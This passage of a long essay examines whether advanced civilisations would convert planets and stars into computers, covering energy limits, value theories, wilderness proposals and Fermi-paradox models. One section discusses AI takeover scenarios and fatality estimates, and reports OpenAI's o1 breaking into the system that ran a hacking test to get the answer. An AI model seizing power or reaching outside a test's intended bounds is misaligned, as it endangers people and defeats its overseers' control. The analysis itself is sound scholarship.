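Moravec's figures suggest that this is a real possibility. His 10¹⁸ bits for a person and their surroundings would fit into a ten-millionth of a kilogram. The 300-kelvin sphere could run about 1.7 × 10³⁴ such people at 10 trillion instructions a second, if each instruction erased one bit. Storing them would take about 1.7 × 10²⁷ kilograms, ten times the heavier material outside the Sun. Whether matter or energy runs out first depends on how often a mind overwrites its memory. If all that heavier material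 were memory, the sphere could erase each bit about once every three hours, and minds that overwrote their memories more often than that would run out of energy first. Moravec's people would take 28 hours to overwrite theirs, so matter is the limit for them. Without the thousandfold allowance he made for their surroundings, they would take 100 seconds, and energy would be the limit. Reason's emphasis on matter therefore suits minds with enormous memories that they seldom change.

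Matter could also be used as fuel. Jupiter's mass, converted entirely into energy, would match the Sun's present output for 14 billion years. Fusing its hydrogen would release less than 1% of that, enough for under 100 million years. Black holes could yield more than fusion. *Physical complexity and black hole quantum computers* (2025) calculates that exactly half of a black hole's energy is available for computing, but this doesn't show that anyone could build such a computer. If planets are most valuable as fuel, their owners would still dismantle them, but would use the material for energy instead of turning it into computronium.

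A black hole might also be a computer. Lloyd considered a one-kilogram hole, about 10⁻²⁷ metres in radius, formed from matter arranged to encode a problem. It would perform about 10³² operations on 10¹⁶ bits before evaporating in about 10⁻¹⁹ seconds, and the answer would be in the radiation it gave off. This works only if black holes process information instead of destroying it. Even then, the hole would hold far fewer bits than the ordinary-matter computer, which could hold 10²⁵.

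Physicists have been wrong about such limits before, as *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (2026) points out. They once thought the Sun shone by slowly contracting, but fusion supplies more than a hundred times as much energy. Dyson found that life in an endlessly expanding universe could process unlimited information with a finite supply of energy by thinking ever more slowly as space cooled. After astronomers discovered that the expansion is speeding up, Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman found that life could process only a finite amount of information. Waiting for a colder universe would still let builders erase more bits with each joule.

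### The delay between the parts

Signals take longer to cross a larger computer. Lloyd compared this crossing time with the time a machine takes to flip a bit. In the ultimate laptop, which is only ten centimetres across, a signal takes about 10 billion times as long to cross the machine as a bit takes to flip. Such a machine suits problems that divide into many independent parts, but it is poorly suited to long chains of reasoning in which each step needs the result of the last. Compressing it shortens the delay but also reduces its memory.

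The delay across a Dyson sphere grows as its temperature falls. To a mind running a million times faster than ours, the crossing times in the table would feel like about 5 years at 1,000 kelvin, 54 years at 300 and 49,000 years at 10. The coldest sphere gets the most computation from its star, but minds on opposite sides could hardly hold a conversation.

In June 2025 about 25 researchers met at MIT to discuss minds built on this scale, mostly around the giant black holes at the centres of galaxies. Curtis, Adams and colleagues (2026), in *The Dyson Minds 2025 Workshop*, reported that gas falling into such a hole can emit 10³⁷ to 10⁴⁰ watts, at least ten billion times the Sun's output. Around a bright hole of a million solar masses, a swarm of panels would have to be about 3.3 light years from the hole to stay at 300 kelvin, so a signal would take more than six years to cross the swarm. Radiation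 and wind from the hole might also wear away unprotected panels in less than a million years. A quiet hole like the one in our own galaxy would allow a much smaller swarm, with panels about 100 times as far from the hole as the Earth is from the Sun, but it gives off far less power.

The participants thought delay might matter more than power in deciding whether such a swarm is one mind or a loose federation of many. Reason's "continuum of thinking matter" could be either. Builders who wanted a single fast mind would choose a small, hot sphere and accept less computing. Those content with many separate minds could spread outwards into the cold, where each mind would still be fast but would wait days for messages from the others.

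## What the computing would be worth, 2003 to 2026

Physics limits how much a star can compute, but it doesn't put a price on the result. Reason's crossover depends on that price and on three other quantities. An owner does better to convert a body now if

C − D > N + W.

As before, C is the value of the computing that the body would add, D is the cost of converting it, and N is its value left in place. The new term, W, is the value of the option to convert it later. The owner loses that option by converting the body now, because the conversion can't be undone.

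Reason's essay on Fight Aging! compares C with N in a single sentence and predicts that N will eventually be smaller. Reason assumes that D is close to zero and doesn't mention W. Reason also writes as if a kilogram of computer were worth as much to the owner of a galaxy as to the owner of one asteroid, and this assumption matters most.

W can be large. Suppose a computer made from an asteroid would run for the roughly 5 billion years the Sun has left. An owner who waits 1,000 years to build it loses one five-millionth of its value. Waiting is the better choice if the owner sees more than one chance in five million of learning, in those years, that dismantling the asteroid would have destroyed something twice as valuable as the computer. The same reasoning applies to each following 1,000 years until the owner has little left to learn. But W exists only for someone who can keep the asteroid,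 and at the frontier in Hanson's model, a colonist who waits loses the asteroid to somebody else.

### The energy to take a planet apart

Pulling a body apart means lifting every layer out of the gravity of the rest. For a ball of uniform density this takes 3GM²/(5R) joules, where G is the gravitational constant (6.67 × 10⁻¹¹), M is the mass in kilograms and R is the radius in metres. Doubling the radius at the same density quadruples the energy per kilogram.

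| Body | Energy needed (J) | Time the Sun takes to emit it | Energy per kilogram (J) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocky asteroid 1 km across | 9 × 10¹⁰ | Under 10⁻¹⁵ seconds | 0.08 |
| Ceres | 7.5 × 10²⁵ | 0.2 seconds | 8 × 10⁴ |
| The Moon | 1.2 × 10²⁹ | 5 minutes | 1.7 × 10⁶ |
| Mercury | 1.8 × 10³⁰ | 78 minutes | 5.4 × 10⁶ |
| The Earth | 2.2 × 10³² | 6.8 days | 3.8 × 10⁷ |
| Jupiter | 2.1 × 10³⁶ | 170 years | 1.1 × 10⁹ |
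| The Sun | 2.3 × 10⁴¹ | 19 million years | 1.1 × 10¹¹ |

These figures ignore dense cores, which would add about a tenth to the Earth's. Dyson's figure for Jupiter was 800 years, including the energy to rearrange the material. Taking apart the small asteroid needs only the energy in 2,600 litres of petrol, but crushing and refining a billion tonnes of rock would take far more.

The builders would soon recover the week of solar output needed to dismantle the Earth. The Earth holds about 3.5% of the solar system's heavier material outside the Sun. Suppose they have already spread the rest around the Sun as a film that collects light and computes, and they add the Earth last. Computing in such a sphere grows only as the fourth root of its material, so adding the Earth increases it by 0.9%. That makes up for the week in a little over two years, or in two centuries if only 1% of the energy does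 useful work. Anyone planning thousands of years ahead can therefore ignore the energy needed to dismantle rocky bodies, much as Reason does, and a case for leaving them alone has to rest on the other terms.

The Sun would take far longer to dismantle, but it could also support the most computing. *on eating the sun*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it the most "nutritious" thing within reach, because Lloyd's limits on speed and memory depend on a computer's energy, and the Sun holds the vast majority of the mass within four light years. One reader commented that it was baffling how casually people discuss this. The reader thought that under any vaguely democratic government most people would want to go on living on Earth in their own bodies, and that a humanity which dismantled the Sun would probably have fallen under something like a fanatical dictatorship.

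Companies already plan to compute off the Earth, though with hardware launched from the ground. In November 2026 the US government authorised SpaceX to launch up to a million data-centre satellites, according to Digital Journal's *U.S. clears SpaceX to launch up to 1 million orbital data-center satellites* (2026). In *Starmind*, Canales (2026) expects a pilot fleet at most, because SpaceX says its goal needs thousands of launches a year, while its Starship rocket has permission for about 145 and has reached orbit twice. (Canales once worked for Viasat, which petitioned against the licence.) *Orbital Data Centers* (2026) puts the budget for launching and building a competitive satellite at 250 to 1,000 dollars a kilogram, but a Falcon 9 launch alone costs about 3,360. The energy needed to put a kilogram into low orbit costs about a dollar as electricity, so today's launch price depends far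 more on rocket technology than on the physical minimum. It is also a poor guide to D for an asteroid, because builders in space would use material that is already there. The plans do show that N already matters to people. An expert quoted in CBS News' *Would filling space with orbital data centers ruin the night sky?* (2026) warned that the satellites "would be visible from everybody's backyard".

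### The last one per cent

C is the difference one body makes to a total, so it depends on how fast the total's worth grows. If worth is proportional to computing, and computing to matter, the last 1% of matter adds 1% of the total, however much the owner already has.

If worth grows as the natural logarithm of computing, every doubling adds the same amount. The last 1% of the computing then adds ln(1/0.99), or about 0.01 units. Going from the computing of one star to that of 10²² stars, roughly the number within reach, adds about 51 units, so the last 1% accounts for about a five-thousandth of the gain.

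If worth is logarithmic, an owner who would give up 0.02 of a unit to keep that last 1% as wilderness would keep it, because converting it would gain them only 0.01. If worth instead grew in proportion to computing, with the same total of 51 units, the last 1% would be worth about half a unit. That is 25 times what the owner would give up for the wilderness, so they would convert it.

Easier conversion doesn't change this. Suppose the value an owner places on wilderness also grows logarithmically, with a hundredth of the weight they give to computing. They do best to leave about 1% of their matter alone, whether they own a moon or a galaxy. If they instead value computing in proportion to its amount, they keep a fixed amount of wilderness, perhaps a few moons, and its share of their holdings shrinks towards zero as the holdings grow. Reason's parks disappear completely only if the owners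 place no value on them or somebody else takes over.

### Lives lost each second

The best-known argument for proportional worth comes from ethics. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, noted that suns are now "illuminating and heating empty rooms" and calculated how many people could be using the light. He estimated that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around our own, contains 10¹³ stars. Using Bradbury's work on Matrioshka brains, he assumed each star could power 10⁴² operations per second. Simulating a human brain takes about 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could support 10³⁸ people at once. If each lives for a century, every century of delay in settling it loses 10³⁸ potential lives, or about 10²⁹ a second.

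His figure for each star is cautious, less than a hundred-thousandth of what a 300-kelvin sphere could do if each operation erased one bit. He also estimated the loss if people kept ordinary bodies, with ten billion around each star, and it still came to more than 10¹³ lives a second. The two estimates of how many people the supercluster could hold differ by a factor of 10¹⁵. If worth is proportional to the number of happy lives, a supercluster full of contented human towns would have one part in 10¹⁵ of the worth its matter could support, little more than an empty one.

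Bostrom concluded that reducing risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so cutting the risk of never settling them by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By this reasoning W is large. Someone who accepts all his figures should still put off dismantling anything irreplaceable while there is a real chance of doing it badly.

The argument depends on adding up lives without giving less weight to later ones or to those in a large population. Bostrom thought it would be enough if some significant part of what matters adds up this way. He was less sure how much individuals would gain for themselves. He observed that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off in well-being than many people with much less money. He suggested that future people might spend resources on longer lives and larger minds without diminishing returns, though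 this is untested because no one has such a mind.

### Why more is not always much better

In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) tried to avoid choosing a theory of value. They assumed that "nearly all goals benefit from more resources" and judged how much value a civilisation could create by how much information it could process and store. Happiness requires minds, knowledge requires storage, and even someone who values actions for their own sake has to change the information in the world to perform them.

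Their assumption is reasonable but weaker than the value premise. It implies that more resources are better but not how much better, so it is consistent with worth that grows logarithmically with resources as well as worth that grows in proportion to them. It also concerns resources in general, not any particular celestial body. A conservationist who wants Saturn left alone benefits from owning ships to guard it but gains nothing by taking Saturn apart.

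Sandberg and colleagues mention two considerations that favour restraint. If knowledge is valuable only when a whole civilisation shares it, settling places too distant for messages adds little. A civilisation unsure of its values may also hedge by leaving room for others, especially where that takes few resources. They also calculate that a joule saved for the far future could power up to 10³⁰ times as much computing, because the universe will be much colder. Fuel therefore has an enormous W, although its owners might still want to gather it early.

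Berezin states the proportional view outright in *Solving the Fermi paradox without assumptions* (2019). He defines an intelligent agent as one that maximises its future freedom of action. With perfect technology any matter can serve as fuel or building material, so he argues that value becomes interchangeable with mass, and a kilogram of granite would be worth as much as a kilogram of gold. But the owner of a galaxy need not want another kilogram as much as the owner of a pebble does, unless all intelligent agents want to hoard, as they do under Berezin's definition. He goes on to argue that the largest hoarder outgrows everyone else until its hoard collapses into a black hole, which seems to defeat the agent's goal of maximising its freedom of action.

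### Computers that build computers

Whether or not it is proportional, the value of computing is its value to someone. In Bostrom's case that is the people living in it, and in Moravec's it is other minds with memory to trade. Reason doesn't name anyone who would value the computing.

In an economy where minds buy processors only to earn the means to buy more, "economically efficient" can still have a meaning. In the 1930s von Neumann showed that an economy that reinvests its whole output has a maximum steady growth rate, so the efficient arrangement is the one that grows fastest. But growth needs unconverted matter. Reason uses the term to predict a state in which the owners have converted everything they can reach. Every arrangement then grows at the same rate, zero, so growth rate can't show which is efficient.

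In a 2012 post on the blog Reflective Disequilibrium, Carl Shulman argued that patient settlers, who turn to their own aims once the race is over, would have a use for the last stars they reach, but locusts would not. He added in the comments that solar panels, antimatter factories and weapons contain little computing. A civilisation bent on growth alone might therefore convert a great deal of matter without producing much thought.

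A reader of the post thought it bizarre to dictate values to beings billions of years away, who would know better what they wanted. On this view, it makes sense to gather matter first and choose a use for it later. The owners would then have a reason to control every star, but also a reason not to rebuild the stars into any one thing until they had chosen a use.

Advanced minds might also want computing for defence. Each would then need as much as its neighbours, so a mind would gain from a second star only if its rival didn't get one too. If all of them refrained from building, each would be as safe as if all had built. Defence can drive minds to turn matter into computers as strongly as any desire for computing itself, but the result is an arms race, which it would be odd to call efficient.

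### A limit on how much is enough

The simplest argument for a limit is that worth proportional to resources would favor wild gambles. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*. One option guarantees a good society that never leaves the solar system. The other offers a 0.001% chance of a nearly ideal universe, and extinction otherwise. There are 20 billion galaxies within reach, so proportional worth makes the gamble far better. Most people would surely refuse it, which suggests that the worth they assign to resources levels off somewhere.

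MacAskill and Moorhouse nevertheless doubt that most kinds of limit change much. Suppose the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, which probably contains a vast number of civilisations too far away ever to meet ours. If others have already filled a million galaxies, filling one more raises the logarithm of the total by about a millionth, and filling a second raises it by almost exactly as much. Our contribution is so small that the curve is nearly straight over the range we can affect, so someone who cares about the whole universe behaves like someone with proportional values.

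A limit on value makes more difference if it applies only to what our own civilisation adds, because one good solar system could then come close to the maximum. But if people add up good and bad separately, with a limit on each, a civilisation filling 10²² stars would lose most of its value if things went badly wrong around just one of them. People who hold this view would have good reason to leave most stars alone, since every new world is another chance of disaster. If they instead subtract the bad from the good before applying the limit, mistakes matter less, but the results are strange. A million galaxies of misery, exactly balanced by enough galaxies of happiness, would be no better or worse than extinction, and adding one happy solar system would make the whole nearly ideal.

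MacAskill and Moorhouse think the remaining views are demanding, meaning that almost any realistic future falls far short of the best one. This helps Reason's case less than it seems to. They argue that if worth is proportional to resources, the best uses of matter are probably far better than nearly all the others. If a market converted the universe into ordinary thinking machinery, the result would then have only a small fraction of its possible worth, and it might have been better to leave the universe alone until somebody knew what to build.

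Their question is also what would truly be best, whereas the crossover depends on what owners want, which can be different. For example, a person might think a thousand galaxies of happy strangers are a thousand times better than one and still not give up a weekend cottage for them.

Owners with different values could also trade. Suppose one wants the solar system left as it is, and another wants as much computing as possible. If each begins with half of every star system, the conservationist could give up its half of everything else in 20 billion galaxies in return for the other half of the solar system. Each would then have much more of what it wants. A mixed population that keeps its agreements could therefore convert nearly everything into computers and still preserve the places people love.

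### Leaving seven eighths

Elvis and Milligan (2019), in *How much of the Solar System should we leave as Wilderness?*, suggest protecting much more than that. They propose that humanity use no more than one eighth of the solar system's exploitable material while the economy is growing exponentially. They exclude the Sun from the total, and perhaps Jupiter, whose gravity may make its material too hard to extract.

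If the economy grew 3.5% a year, about the historical growth rate of iron use, it would double every 20 years. Starting from today's iron production, it would reach the one-eighth limit in the asteroid belt in about 400 years. Using the whole belt would take only three more doublings, so people would have 60 years to stop the growth before the iron ran out. Opening up the Kuiper Belt, the icy bodies beyond Neptune, would add about another 60 years, and the far more distant Oort cloud another 80. Elvis and Milligan also point out that rules are easier to make early, before anyone has an interest in breaking them.

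Their limit would leave plenty of material at first, because an eighth of the belt's iron is more than a million times the Earth's known reserves. Builders of a Dyson sphere could also work within it, since by the fourth-root rule an eighth of the material yields 59% of the computing. If they could reach a second star, they could leave seven eighths of each system alone and still do 19% more computing than by using all the material around one star.

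Elvis and Milligan would allow heavier use of one place in exchange for restraint elsewhere, and suggest that a tonne taken from Ceres might count double. They want the remainder, which they call wilderness, mainly as a margin for stopping growth before resources run out. The rule could lapse once the economy had stopped growing exponentially, and they don't discuss what people might do afterwards. Their argument concerns W in the inequality. It might delay conversion while the reserve was useful, but it would give no one a reason to keep Saturn once they were sure they could stop in time.

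Other proposals rely on N. *Is the Solar System a Wilderness or a Construction Site?* (2025) describes a conservationist tradition in which people have duties towards planets and moons themselves and should leave them as untouched as possible. The paper notes that supporters cite the US Wilderness Act and the Antarctic Treaty as proof that such protection can work. Both are less than a century old, and neither has been tested by pressure like that from a civilisation short of matter.

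### The Earth's share of sunlight

The Earth catches about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Builders of a Dyson sphere could leave a gap for that light and lose very little energy, and some optimists infer that a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people, would do so. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), rejected this inference in 2024 in MIRI's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*. He points out that the same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, and Arnault doesn't give $77 to everyone who would like it. If an AI placed no value on the Earth, any gain from converting it would be reason enough to do so.

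Yudkowsky also argues that people couldn't buy the sunlight. David Ricardo's law of comparative advantage shows that two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, but it assumes that both continue to exist. It doesn't imply that people would produce more of what an AI wants with the Earth's sunlight than the AI could. Horses could still work after cars arrived, but for many owners their work was no longer worth the cost of feeding them.

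His argument depends on at least one AI wanting all the light. He expects companies to build one, because they train their systems to solve ever harder problems and replace any that give up easily. His example is OpenAI's o1, which in a 2024 hacking test found that its target had failed to start. It got into the system that ran the test, launched a new copy of the target and had it print the answer. This is evidence of persistence at a set task, which falls short of wanting all the light.

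The gap in the sphere is the smallest loss from sparing the Earth. Builders confined to the solar system would lose 0.9% of their computing by leaving the Earth's rock unused, about 20 million times as much as they would lose by leaving the Earth its sunlight. For builders who can reach 10²² stars, even the rock is negligible. The largest loss probably comes from delay. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, estimates that keeping people alive would slow an AI's industrial expansion by less than a month, and very probably by less than a year. As in Bostrom's calculation, a year is less than a billionth of the time available.

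Greenblatt therefore thinks that an AI that had seized power would need to care about people only slightly to keep them alive. It might have picked up a little concern in training. It might also expect other powers that care about us, such as aliens it meets later, to reward it for keeping us alive. He puts the chance of at least slight concern at about 85%, and the chance that it exists and is enough at about 70%. Allowing for other dangers, such as deaths during the takeover, he still expects about half of all people to die if an AI seizes power, with a 25% chance of extinction.

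A commenter on Redwood Research accepted the reasoning but put the chance that an AI would care even a little at only 10% to 15%. The commenter thought that an AI trained well enough to care about real people probably wouldn't have seized power. If training had instilled that concern badly, the AI might create crude simulated humans that endlessly say they are pleased. The commenter added that aliens would have to want humans in particular, when the AI could offer them a trillion other happy beings.

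Both sides accept that sparing the Earth would take very little of an AI's resources. They disagree about whether N would be exactly zero, and nobody has evidence from a mind of the relevant kind. People spend far more than a billionth of their income on national parks, but they evolved among other animals and grew up with landscapes, so their habits are a weak guide. Yudkowsky adds that a fortune of $170 billion runs out after about 2.2 billion gifts of $77, and there are far more possible things to spend it on, so a little generosity spread at random would probably miss the Earth. An AI that people made and trained on their writing seems less likely to miss it than a mind with no connection to people, though we still can't infer from this what it would want to preserve.

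An AI that cared slightly about people might still not save the planet, because it could keep them in a shelter, or as software, while the oceans boiled. Greenblatt reckons that preserving people only as software could take about a trillionth of an AI's resources, perhaps a thousandth of his upper limit for preserving the Earth. Slight concern could also fail if several AIs were racing one another and couldn't agree to slow down, because an AI that delayed by a month might lose a large part of everything it hoped to own.

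## How far conversion could spread and why we might be early, 1996 to 2026

Sparing the Earth would require an expanding civilisation to give up very little, because almost everything it could want is elsewhere. Under Reason's reach premise, conversion will eventually reach all of it, and under the commonness premise, other civilisations should have set out long before us. In 1996 Hanson asked what their absence implies for our own future, and he revised his answer in 1998.

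### The Great Filter

*The Great Filter* (Hanson, 1998) lists nine stages between dead matter and a civilisation visible from far away: a suitable star system, something that reproduces (such as RNA), simple cells, complex cells, sexual reproduction, many-celled life, tool-using animals with big brains, humanity today, and an explosion of colonies. About a billion trillion stars lie in our past universe, and none seems to have produced the last stage, so at least one step must be much less likely than it looks. Hanson called the whole obstacle the Great Filter.

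The filter could be several smaller barriers rather than one enormous one. If there were eight equally hard steps, and a star had about a 1 in 420 chance of passing each, only about one star in a billion trillion would pass them all.

Hanson was more worried about where the filter is. If the hard steps are behind us, we have been lucky and may have a great future. But if every step so far was easy, the improbable ones must still be ahead, and something will probably stop us before we spread to the stars. He therefore thought finding life elsewhere would be bad news, and worse the further that life had evolved. He also thought our descendants had better than a one in a thousand chance of expanding at nearly the speed of light within a million years. Even those odds are far too hopeful if every past step was easy.

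The fossil record might show whether the past steps were hard. Hanson imagined someone with one hour to open five locks by trial and error, when the locks would normally take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours. The person will almost certainly fail, but when all five locks do open in time, the two easy ones take about their usual time, the third takes 0.20 hours on average, and the last two take 0.24 hours each, with 0.24 hours left over. So among successes, hard steps take about the same time no matter how hard they are.

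Life appeared within about 0.5 billion years of the Earth's cooling, and large complex cells about 2 billion years after that. Evolution sped up about 0.8 billion years later, many-celled life left its first substantial fossils after about another 0.5 billion, and humans arrived about 0.6 billion after that. Hanson noticed that complex cells turn up in the record just when oxygen filled the air, which could not happen until the iron in the oceans had rusted. The 2-billion-year wait for complex cells may therefore be due to slow chemistry instead of luck.

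### Six hours of sunlight

Hanson took travel between galaxies for granted. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, worked out what it would take. They proposed dismantling Mercury to build a swarm of solar collectors, then using its power to launch a self-copying probe at every galaxy within reach.

Bradbury's unpublished analysis of taking planets apart inspired this stage. Solar collectors made from Mercury's rock power the removal of more rock, starting with one square kilometre of panels. A third of the sunlight becomes usable power, a tenth of that power lifts rock into space, and half of the rock becomes new collectors, which take five years to make. Mercury is gone after 31 years, and most of its rock is removed in the last four. The collectors would be about half a millimetre thick if spread around the Sun at Mercury's distance.

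In Armstrong and Sandberg's design, the part of the probe that copies itself weighs 30 grams, including its artificial intelligence. They defended this by pointing to acorns, which can weigh a gram and build a tree that makes more acorns. They also considered 500 tonnes, the weight of a 1980 design, as a cautious upper limit. Electromagnetic guns launch the probes, so each one needs fuel only for braking.

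| Launch speed (share of light speed) | Braking rocket | Probe mass at launch | Farthest target (billion light years) | Galaxies reached | Probes per galaxy | Time to gather the energy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nuclear fission | 35 tonnes | 4.0 | 116 million | 2 | 30 minutes |
| 80% | Nuclear fusion | 15 tonnes | 7.6 | 762 million | 2 | 6 hours |
| 99% | Antimatter | 5 kg | 13.3 | 4.1 billion | 40 | 2.3 hours |

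The distances are present-day values. The last column assumes that the swarm captures a third of the Sun's output and that the guns lose half the energy they receive. With 500-tonne payloads, the three launches would take about 900, 11,400 and 4,400 years, which is very short compared with the life of a star. On arrival, a probe builds its own swarm and sends copies to the stars around it, so two or three generations of probes are enough to settle a galaxy.

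Armstrong and Sandberg thought their weakest assumptions were about the rockets and the dust between galaxies. The fuel a rocket needs grows exponentially as its exhaust gets slower. If the fission rocket's exhaust were half as fast, the 35-tonne probe would have to weigh about 32 million tonnes. At 99% of light speed, they expected dust to let only about one probe in 31 survive the trip to the farthest galaxies, so they planned to send 40 to each. That gives only a 73% chance that at least one arrives, though most galaxies are nearer. With ten times as much dust, about one probe in 740 trillion would survive, and the swarm would need more than a year to launch enough of them at a single galaxy. They concluded that this much dust would make it hard to get beyond our own small group of galaxies.

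If we could send probes to other galaxies, other civilizations could have done so too. Armstrong and Sandberg counted the galaxies from which probes could already have reached us. They found 2.6 million for probes that left 2 billion years ago at half the speed of light, and 388 million for probes that left 5 billion years ago at 99% of the speed of light. Anyone who explains the empty sky by saying that intelligence rarely arises, or rarely leaves home, has to assume this is rarer by the same factor than if probes could come only from our own galaxy.

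Kipping extended this to the whole universe in 2026. In his model, every galaxy has the same small chance per year of producing an expander, which then spreads in all directions at a fixed speed and leaves no room for new observers behind it. If expanders travel at a tenth of light speed and could first appear 4.5 billion years after the Big Bang, half the universe would be full by now if one galaxy in a million had ever produced one. If they travel near light speed, one in a billion is enough. On these figures, intelligence could still be common, but only if almost none of it expands. That is hard to reconcile with Reason's view that growth is the normal result of intelligence.

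Armstrong and Sandberg also gave a motive for spreading other than wanting matter. A government might fear that rebels would escape to distant galaxies and come back stronger, or that aliens would get there first. It could then fill the universe with "police probes" that only stop others from building. Such a civilisation would reach every galaxy but convert hardly any of them, so evidence that travel takes few resources supports only part of the reach premise.

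### Where the journey ends

Reason describes conversion spreading outwards "without end", but the accelerating expansion of space limits how far it can go. The distance to a remote galaxy can grow faster than a traveller can cover it. Sandberg estimates that a traveller leaving today at almost the speed of light could reach galaxies that are now up to about 15 billion light years away. That region is roughly 3% of the volume we can observe. A rough count in *Preliminary Notes on Colonizing the Universe* (2026) gives 1 to 10 billion galaxies within reach. MacAskill and Moorhouse's figure was 20 billion, and the difference depends largely on the minimum size at which a cluster of stars counts as a galaxy.

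Slower probes can reach far fewer galaxies. The expansion of the universe also gradually slows a coasting probe relative to the galaxies it passes. A probe launched at half the speed of light can travel at most 4 billion light years. If it stops every billion years to refuel and regain its speed, it can travel 7.5 billion light years and reach more than six times as many galaxies. Stopping adds much less range for probes that already travel close to the speed of light.

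The limit also moves inwards by one part in 15 billion each year, so each year of delay puts about one more galaxy permanently out of reach. Owners who took 1,000 years to decide what to build would lose about 1,000 galaxies out of more than five billion. The value of being able to convert a body later, which Reason leaves out, easily outweighs this loss, provided that no rival is on the way.

In about 100 billion years, even the galaxies that probes reach will be able to exchange messages or matter only within clusters held together by their own gravity. Reason's "continuum of thinking matter" would break up into separate clusters that could not trade with one another or enforce agreements between them.

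A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Relativistic Colonization*, suggests that competition might also leave much less matter to convert. Armstrong and Sandberg's probes stay dormant on the way and then need tens of thousands of years to spread through the galaxy where they land. Probes that gathered material and copied themselves in flight could arrive at all of its stars at once, and would win most of them even if they set out 10,000 years later. They would also burn much of the matter along their path for fuel. One commenter replied that going from 99% to 99.9% of light speed takes a huge amount of energy for very little gain. It takes about three and a half times as much energy for under 1% more speed, and a detour to pick up fuel could easily lose more time than that saves.

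### Guessing in ranges

Easy space travel makes an empty sky harder to explain if intelligence is common. The simplest explanation is that we are alone, and Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) showed in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this is much less surprising than most people had thought.

They started from the Drake equation, which Frank Drake devised to estimate the number of civilisations we could detect in our galaxy. It multiplies seven quantities:

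N = R × fp × ne × fl × fi × fc × L

R is the number of stars that form each year, fp is the share of stars with planets, and ne is the number of habitable planets per star with planets. The term fl is the share of habitable planets where life begins, fi is the share of those that produce intelligence, and fc is the share of intelligent species that become detectable. L is the number of years they stay detectable. People usually multiply their best guesses for these terms.

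Sandberg and colleagues used a made-up example to explain why multiplying single estimates misleads. Suppose the probability that a star produces intelligence is the product of nine factors, each of which could be anything from 0 to 0.2. Setting every factor to 0.1 gives one chance in a billion per star, or about 100 civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars, and the chance of an empty galaxy is less than 1 in 10⁴³. But if the nine values are drawn at random from their ranges, the galaxy is empty 21% of the time, because a few low values are enough to make the product tiny.

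Published estimates of N, the number of civilisations in our galaxy, span 11 orders of magnitude. When Sandberg and colleagues randomly combined the published values for each factor of N, they got a 30% chance that we are alone in the galaxy and a 10% chance that we are alone in the observable universe. When they used their own ranges, which reflect scientific uncertainty about the origin of life, the chances rose to 52% and 38%. The average of N was still 27 million, because a small share of the possibilities have very many civilisations. The average can therefore be in the millions even if it is more likely than not that we are alone in the galaxy.

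Most of the uncertainty about whether we are alone comes from fl, the fraction of habitable planets on which life begins. Sandberg and colleagues give the rate at which life begins a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude around one origin per habitable planet. If life began with a random search among molecules, the odds fall exponentially with the size of the molecule required, so a modest doubt about size becomes an enormous doubt about the odds. The result should be less convincing to anyone who thinks chemists can narrow this range. With a standard deviation of 5 orders of magnitude, and everything else unchanged, the chance that we are alone in the observable universe would drop from 38% to about 1%, though the chance that we are alone in the galaxy would still be around 30%.

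They then adjusted their estimates because nobody has found any aliens. Failed searches for signals from nearby stars hardly change the figures. If nobody has ever settled our part of the galaxy, the chance that we are alone rises to 99.6% for the galaxy and 85% for the observable universe. The second figure depends on how easy settlement is, so Armstrong and Sandberg's calculation supports the conclusion that we are alone at least as much as it makes the absence of aliens more puzzling.

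This also answers Hanson's worry. As with Reason's premises, the empty sky mainly lowers the estimate for whatever was most uncertain beforehand, which here is the origin of life. In their settlement case, the middle estimate for fl falls by a factor of about 10³⁷, while the one for L barely moves. The filter is therefore probably behind us. That conclusion would change if scientists narrowed their uncertainty about the past steps to about seven orders of magnitude, or if they became as uncertain about the future steps as they are about the past ones.

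Extra galaxies also matter little when the uncertainty is this wide. The observable universe offers about 10 billion times as many chances for life as our galaxy, yet the probability that we are alone falls only from 52% for the galaxy to 38% for the observable universe. That is about 1.4 percentage points for each tenfold increase in chances, so the 388 million galaxies that Armstrong and Sandberg added would lower the probability by about 12 points.

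### A deadline set by others

Being alone explains why nobody has come here, but not why we exist so early. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021) address that puzzle in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*. About 95% of stars last longer than the Sun, some of them 2,000 times longer. If life must pass *n* hard steps to reach our level, its chance of doing so grows as the *n*th power of the time available. With six steps, a planet that stays habitable ten times as long has a million times the chance. Most advanced life should therefore appear around small, long-lived stars far in the future. They calculate that more than 99% of it would come after us unless there are fewer than three hard steps and no planet stays habitable for more than 50 billion years.

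They suggest that we are early because there is a deadline. Some civilisations, which they call "grabby", spread at a steady speed, visibly change everything they take and never let go of it. Once they fill the universe, nobody new can arise in empty space, so anybody who looks out at an empty sky must have appeared before then. The model has three parameters:

- **The number of hard steps.** The Earth has about 1.1 billion years left before complex life becomes impossible, and life took about 0.4 billion years to begin. Since hard steps should leave equal gaps in the planet's 5.4-billion-year window, the first figure implies about 4 steps and the second 12 or 13. Hanson, Martin and their co-authors took 6 for the model, and considered 3 to 12 plausible.
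- **How often grabby civilisations appear.** They assumed that our date is a typical date for one to be born, which fixes the rate to within about a factor of two.
- **How fast they spread.** At a typical birth date, grabby civilisations hold a third to a half of all space. If they were slow, we would see huge altered patches in the sky. We don't, so they probably travel at more than about three quarters of light speed.

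With these values, grabby civilisations already control 40% to 50% of the universe, and we would meet one in 200 million to 2 billion years. Each ends up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. Even the larger figure is about a thousandth of the number that probes from here could otherwise reach, counting galaxies the same way. Neighbouring civilisations would stop our spread long before the expansion of space did.

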